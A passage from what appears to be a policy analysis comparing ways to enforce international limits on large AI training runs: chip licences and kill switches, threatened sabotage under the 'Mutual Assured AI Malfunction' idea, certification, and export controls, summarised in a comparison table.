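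The licences would have to be short, because a 30-day licence would not stop a run that takes 23 days. Even with a weekly licence, if the other government discovered the run in the first hour and refused to renew the licence, 10,000 chips could still perform about three times the permitted 10²⁴ operations before they stopped.

Shared licences could stop a run by the United States or China without a vote or an attack. So could switches inside each country's large chip clusters that would let the other shut them off permanently, an option that Scher and colleagues mention but do not adopt. It is hard to imagine either country accepting such controls. Each would have to let its rival shut down computers that its companies, hospitals and perhaps armed forces needed, and might suspect the rival of withholding approval to win an unrelated dispute. The hardware changes also need more development,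 as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge, and the millions of chips already in use have no such locks.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". Hendrycks directs an AI safety centre, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They argue that armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that a ban would prohibit, and that each side would keep developing them in secret because it feared the other was doing so.

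"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, expects rival powers to deter each other. If one country tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, others would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and knowing this would discourage anyone from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear balance in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Because large data centres are hard to hide or defend, it argues that this threat already exists between the leading powers.

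Such a regime would have no board, referral or veto. A rival's intelligence service would discover the project, and the rival would decide how to respond. The regime would also address the problem that a decisive lead creates for reciprocity, because the injured state would act before the violator could gain that lead.

The United States or China could not veto sabotage, but either could retaliate far more forcefully than a weak state could. An attack on such a state's laboratory could draw in a powerful ally, and an attack on the United States or China could lead to a wider conflict between nuclear powers. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain in advance how they would respond to different threats, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial facility by mistake.

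Hendrycks and colleagues suggest safeguards that include inspections and an understanding that neither side would fortify its data centres, modelled on the ABM Treaty's ban on nationwide missile defences. If the United States or China refused inspectors or broke that understanding, the other would have to choose between accepting the breach and escalating, which would partly bring back the problem that deterrence was supposed to avoid.

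The paper's examples also suggest that strength protects a violator. The cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges went ahead, but the United States never carried out its early-1960s plans to cripple China's nuclear programme, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Deterrence would be especially unlikely to enforce the limit in the test case. Companies have already trained models with 10²⁵ operations or more, so another run of that size would not look like a bid for world domination, and a rival would be very unlikely to risk war over it. Deterrence might discourage a much larger and more alarming project, but each government would have to guess how large a project the other would tolerate. It would give up useful research if it guessed too low and could start a conflict if it guessed too high.

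### The designs compared

The table gives the most likely result of the same forbidden run under each design, assuming that governments had adopted it.

| Design | Weak state | Close ally of the United States or China | United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that refers cases to the Security Council | Finding, then possible UN sanctions, probably after the run is over | Finding possible; the protector can veto sanctions | Finding possible if inspectors get in; the violator can veto sanctions |
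| MIRI draft with a US–China Council | Quick inspection; loss of chips, sanctions or force | The protector can block an inspection and a finding; the other power may act alone | The violator can block an inspection and a finding; the other power can attack, leave or accept the violation |
| Certification backed by trade bans | Loss of certificate, chips and export markets | Same penalty on paper; the protector can lobby against it | Penalty very costly for those who apply it; military laboratories exempt |
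| Export controls on chips | Loss of new chips | China's allies lose new chips; American allies do so only if Washington agrees | China slows down but can finish the run; the United States keeps its supply |
| Chips that need approval from both powers | Chips stop if either power refuses approval | Chips stop if the rival power refuses approval | Chips stop if the other power refuses approval, but neither is likely to accept the locks |
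| Threatened sabotage | Sabotage possible at fairly low risk | Sabotage could bring in the protector | Sabotage could lead to war and is unlikely over a run of this size |
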